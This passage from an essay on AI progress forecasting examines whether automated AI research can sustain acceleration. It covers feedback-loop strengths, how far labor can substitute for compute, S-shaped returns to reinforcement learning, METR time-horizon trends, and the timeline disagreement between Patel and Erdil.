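Cotra's tenfold figure is also hard to reconcile with Greenblatt's best guess in the spring that AI made Anthropic's staff about 1.55 times as fast. If both were right, the boost would have grown more than sixfold in about seven months. Greenblatt had little confidence in the earlier figure, and it may have been too small, but the gap is still a reason to treat the tenfold figure as a rough guess.

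### Whether AI can outpace the growing difficulty of research

New ideas have become harder to find in many fields. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) cites research by Bloom and colleagues, who found that research effort has risen across a range of industries while the productivity of that effort has fallen. Progress can still accelerate if more contributors work in parallel and share their methods to reduce repeated work, and AI agents can do both.

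AI progress can keep accelerating on its own only if each improvement brings enough extra research to produce a larger one. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this loop into three links: more capable models supply more research labor, more labor adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that the strength of such a loop depends on the product of the strengths of its links.

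Suppose a 1% gain in capability brings 2% more labor, 1% more labor brings 0.5% more research effort, and 1% more effort brings 0.8% more capability. The product is $2\times 0.5\times 0.8=0.8$. Because this is below 1, the growth rate would gradually fall if nothing else increased. If 1% more effort instead brought 1.2% more capability, the product would be 1.2 and growth would accelerate. A modest error in one of these estimates can therefore change the forecast from slowing growth to accelerating growth.

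A rough calculation from existing data, published by Cunningham and colleagues in September, suggests that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger. METR's assessment of Anthropic came later. Davidson takes it as evidence that the first link is much stronger than expected and the other two slightly stronger, but thinks the outcome is still uncertain. Forethought had already argued that the effort needed to improve AI software was probably growing more slowly than the software was improving, which would be enough for an acceleration.

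In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill list several things that could end an acceleration early, including shortages of data and of compute for training models, running them and doing experiments. They did not find overwhelming evidence for any of these, and they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### How far labor can replace computing

The second link is the hardest to judge, because it depends on how well extra researchers can make up for a lack of chips. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. One said that a shortage of compute was already delaying experiments, so adding a lot of labor would not speed up research enormously.

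*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes the trade-off with an elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how easily labor can replace computing. If the two have equal weight, computing stays fixed and labor grows by a factor of $L$, research output grows by a factor of

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}L^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\right)^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

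At $\sigma=1$ this becomes $L^{0.5}$, which is Cotra's assumption. Below 1, output has a ceiling, however much labor a company adds.

| $\sigma$ | Output with 10 times the labor | With 100 times the labor | With unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |

The last two rows are almost the same with ten times the labor, and METR's estimate is far too imprecise to distinguish them, but they differ enormously later on. Past data don't settle the question either, because the study got divergent results from two ways of specifying its model. Davidson similarly concludes that Anthropic's acceleration is evidence against the view that extra labor barely helps, but doesn't test whether computing will cap research at several times today's pace.

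Davidson is also concerned that some improvements may only work, or only become visible, in larger training runs. If so, researchers could not find them by running more small experiments, however fast they worked.

Kwa estimates that computing power has so far grown threefold a year, which at a weight of 0.45 would raise research output about 1.6-fold a year with no extra labor. Companies can't count on this growth indefinitely. In an August 2026 conversation with Dwarkesh Patel, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis estimated that about a third of the computing power coming online this year is for OpenAI and Anthropic. Even if the two companies took all of it, their supply of new computing power would only triple, which is about a year's growth at the current rate.

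Becker (2025), in *Long Tasks and Experienced Open Source Dev Productivity*, asks how a slowdown in compute growth around 2028 would affect when an agent can do a task that takes a person a month. Suppose progress is proportional to growth in the logarithm of compute, and the agent is two years from that milestone when the slowdown begins. If compute then takes two years to triple instead of one, the agent will need four years instead of two. This delay could happen even if tests still separated models and developers had all the training tasks they wanted.

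### Diminishing returns to reinforcement learning

The compute used for reinforcement learning can grow very quickly while it is a small part of the training budget, because developers can move compute to it from other kinds of training. Suppose total training compute triples every year, and reinforcement learning's share rises from 1% to 10% and then to 50%. Its compute grows 30-fold in the first year and 15-fold in the second. After that, its share can at most double, so its compute soon grows no faster than the total.

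Each additional unit of computing may also bring less improvement. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes a model's performance with an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

Here $R_0$ is the score before this training, $C$ is the compute used and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and $B$ controls how sharply the score rises. A training recipe that raises the score quickly at first can have a lower ceiling than a slower one.

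In the table's made-up example, both recipes start from a score of zero and have a $B$ of 1. The fast recipe has a ceiling of 60 and gets halfway there with 1 unit of compute. The slow one has a ceiling of 80 and needs 4 units to get halfway.

| Units of computing | Fast recipe | Slow recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 16 |
| 8 | 53 | 53 |
| 100 | 59 | 77 |

The fast recipe gains 23 points between 1 and 8 units but only 6 more between 8 and 100. A developer who knew only this recipe might conclude that further reinforcement learning would help little, although the slow recipe would still be improving.

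Developers can't easily tell how close they are to a ceiling. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that only very long runs show it reliably, and that most of its runs covered just the early part of the curve. It had enough data to estimate a ceiling only for models with 20 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than leading models. The ceiling for these small models could be predicted from their loss in pretraining, the initial training on text. If that also holds for large models, developers could raise the ceiling by improving pretraining.

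The ceiling also applies to a particular set of tasks, so a model that has reached it could still improve on harder ones if there are enough environments to train it on. There is a good case that the very fast growth of reinforcement learning can't last, but the published curves don't show when more of it will stop improving leading models.

### A forecast of slower growth in 2026 or 2027

In early 2026, a forecaster predicted that this limit would soon slow the growth of METR's time horizons. The forecaster estimated that horizons had doubled about every 3.5 months since 2024, compared with every seven months before, and considered rapid growth in reinforcement learning a likely reason. The forecaster said the seven-month pace would probably return once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing, with the slowdown beginning in 2026 and complete in 2027.

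Time horizons have turned out to be a poor way to check this, because METR considers its estimates unreliable above 16 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours 20 minutes when Anthropic released it in November 2025. From there, horizons would pass 16 hours in May 2026 if they doubled every 3.5 months, and in October if they doubled every seven. By November, either rate would have put horizons above that limit. METR's November review found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that is consistent with either doubling time.

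Other evidence counts against a slowdown in 2026. The forecaster expected progress to slow from its pace in 2024 and 2025, but METR estimates that Anthropic has since been improving its models about twice as fast as it did in roughly those years, and Google DeepMind reported a steady pace. The best evidence for the forecast is about reliability. Inside OpenAI, agents' 80% horizon grew much more slowly than their 50% horizon, and some people who looked at METR's data early in the year thought the 80% horizon had already returned to its older, slower trend.

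The forecaster had said the prediction could fail if models became useful enough to speed up research inside AI companies. The forecaster expected this to double the pace of research once horizons reached about six months, which would happen in early 2028 if the fast trend continued. METR's estimate suggests that the pace had already doubled at Anthropic by October 2026, when even the fast trend implied a horizon of only about 50 hours. Returns to reinforcement learning may still have faded as predicted, with AI's help in research making up for the loss. The forecast for 2027 is still unresolved.

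### Why Patel and Erdil disagree

Early in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away. Patel now thinks AI could match the best AI researchers within months, and expects it to be at least as good as the best experts in every field soon after that, by 2030.

Rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason Patel changed his mind. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025, they reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research, like mathematics, mostly rewards persistence and the ability to connect ideas from different fields. One example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes people could have invented it two years earlier, since many already knew about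 attention, its central mechanism.

AI's results in mathematics are good evidence that it can find and combine ideas when checking them takes little compute. They are much weaker evidence of what it can do in a field where checking an idea can mean training a large model. Even if an AI system had thought of the transformer in 2015, someone would still have needed the chips to show that it worked.

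Ege Erdil, a founder of Mechanize who now works at Google DeepMind, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, puts the chance above 50%. Erdil still expects models to keep improving, and by the end of 2027 he expects AI to beat any video game on the online store Steam and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

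Erdil says they disagree over the premise of a "software-only singularity", the idea that AI systems with a fixed supply of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data could keep making AI research more efficient, with gains that compound many times over before fading. Erdil thinks this is 10–20% likely in the next three years.

Patel's forecast relies on something close to this premise. In a reply to critics, Patel expects automated research to compress the progress between GPT-3 and GPT-6, which OpenAI released about six years apart, into one year. If compute tripled in each of those six years, it grew about 700-fold. In one year it would grow only threefold, so better software would have to make up nearly all the difference. The disagreement is somewhat smaller than the 2030 and 2040 dates suggest, because full automation may include physical work that Patel's forecast leaves out.

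Someone could accept that AI will soon automate AI research and still doubt this premise. After METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all moved their forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Their update relies on METR's guess that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If Tadepalli is right that the share is below half, there is less reason to expect a superhuman AI researcher so soon, and more reason to expect compute to limit progress after that.

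Toner and colleagues warn that new evidence may not settle this kind of dispute. People who expect rapid progress can treat each obstacle as temporary, while people who expect a plateau can say that AI has automated only the easy work so far. The most informative case would be a company whose computing power stopped growing while its use of AI agents continued to rise. Erdil's doubts would be much harder to defend if the company's models kept improving at an accelerating rate for a year. If progress slowed within months, Patel's forecast would look much less plausible, even if no benchmark were saturated.
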